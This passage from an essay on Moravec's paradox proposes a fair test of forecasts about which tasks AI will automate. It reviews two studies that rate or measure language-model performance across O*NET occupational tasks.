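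These results count against the idea that the two kinds of difficulty are completely unrelated. They are weaker evidence for Erdil's explanation, because a bigger maze takes more steps for any solver, whatever its evolutionary history. They are also compatible with Moravec's paradox. A long multiplication is harder than a short one for both people and computers, and a cluttered photograph is harder than a clear one. But even the longest multiplication can be easier for a computer than the clearest photograph. The correlation can then be positive within arithmetic and within vision, but negative across the two combined.

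### A fair test

A fair test of forecast errors would need the following:

1. **A random sample of tasks** from an inventory that AI researchers didn't write. O\*NET is the obvious choice, but it lists only what people do for pay. Nobody has a job crossing a room or recognizing their mother, so the organizers would have to add everyday activities from another source, such as diaries of how people spend their time. Otherwise the test would leave out the abilities of Moravec's one-year-old.
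2. **Ratings of human difficulty made in advance.** Raters who already know that machines can do a task may decide that it was never very hard. The ratings could use the time a task takes, the training it needs, or the share of adults who can do it.
3. **Dated forecasts** with probabilities, from the same people for every type of task, and an exact definition of success for each.
4. **Results for every task,** including the unmet ones. Someone would have to pay to test tasks that no company cares about.

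Forecasts can be scored before machines have done every task. Suppose forecasters consider 100 reasoning tasks and 100 manual tasks, and give each a 30% chance that machines will do it by 2032. If they are right on average, machines will do about 30 of each. If machines do 50 reasoning tasks and 10 manual ones, the common account is correct that forecasters underestimate AI on reasoning and overestimate it on manual work. If machines do 50 and 45, the forecasters underestimated AI on both.

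Nobody has run such a test, but two studies have parts of it.

In *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, Schaal (2025) had three language models rate all of the roughly 19,000 tasks in the O\*NET inventory on four factors, drawn largely from Erdil's essay: how much people vary at the task, how much training data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and whether the brain has better algorithms for it. Management, science and engineering came out as the most exposed to automation, and maintenance, farming and construction as the least.

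Schaal notes that this closely matches Erdil's predictions. But the ratings apply Erdil's own theory, so the match shows only that the models followed it. The index contains no dates or actual results. Model ratings can also be unreliable. One of the three models gave high scores to nearly every job with "technician" in its title. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that language models are poor judges of which questions students find hard, and that larger models tend to agree with each other rather than with the students. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that the ratings are right, though Schaal takes it as a sign that the method is robust.

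In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gave 41 language models realistic examples of more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks. People with experience of the work made over 60,000 judgments of the answers and found about 60% of the answers good enough to use without changes.

Tasks that take people longer were also harder for the models, but only slightly. Starting from a 60% success rate, a task that takes people ten times as long lowers the rate by about 6.6 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues found a slope four times as steep in METR's data, which mostly covers software and research tasks. That slope would lower the rate by about 26 points. They considered several explanations, including errors in the recorded times, and thought the most likely was that the tasks were different. The link between human and machine difficulty therefore depends heavily on which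 tasks are counted, at least when difficulty is measured by how long people take.

The study can't test the paradox, because Mertens and colleagues left out purely physical work and kept only tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model would save time. The success rate was highest for installation, maintenance and repair, at 69%, and lowest for law, at just under 50%. The models only had to handle the written parts of a repairer's job, so these rates don't show that AI is better at repairing boilers than at legal work.

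Mertens and colleagues also project that by 2030 the best models will produce usable answers for 88% to 97% of such tasks, if progress continues at its recent pace. Anyone could check this forecast in 2030 against the same list of tasks, but the result would not show whether machines can do laundry.
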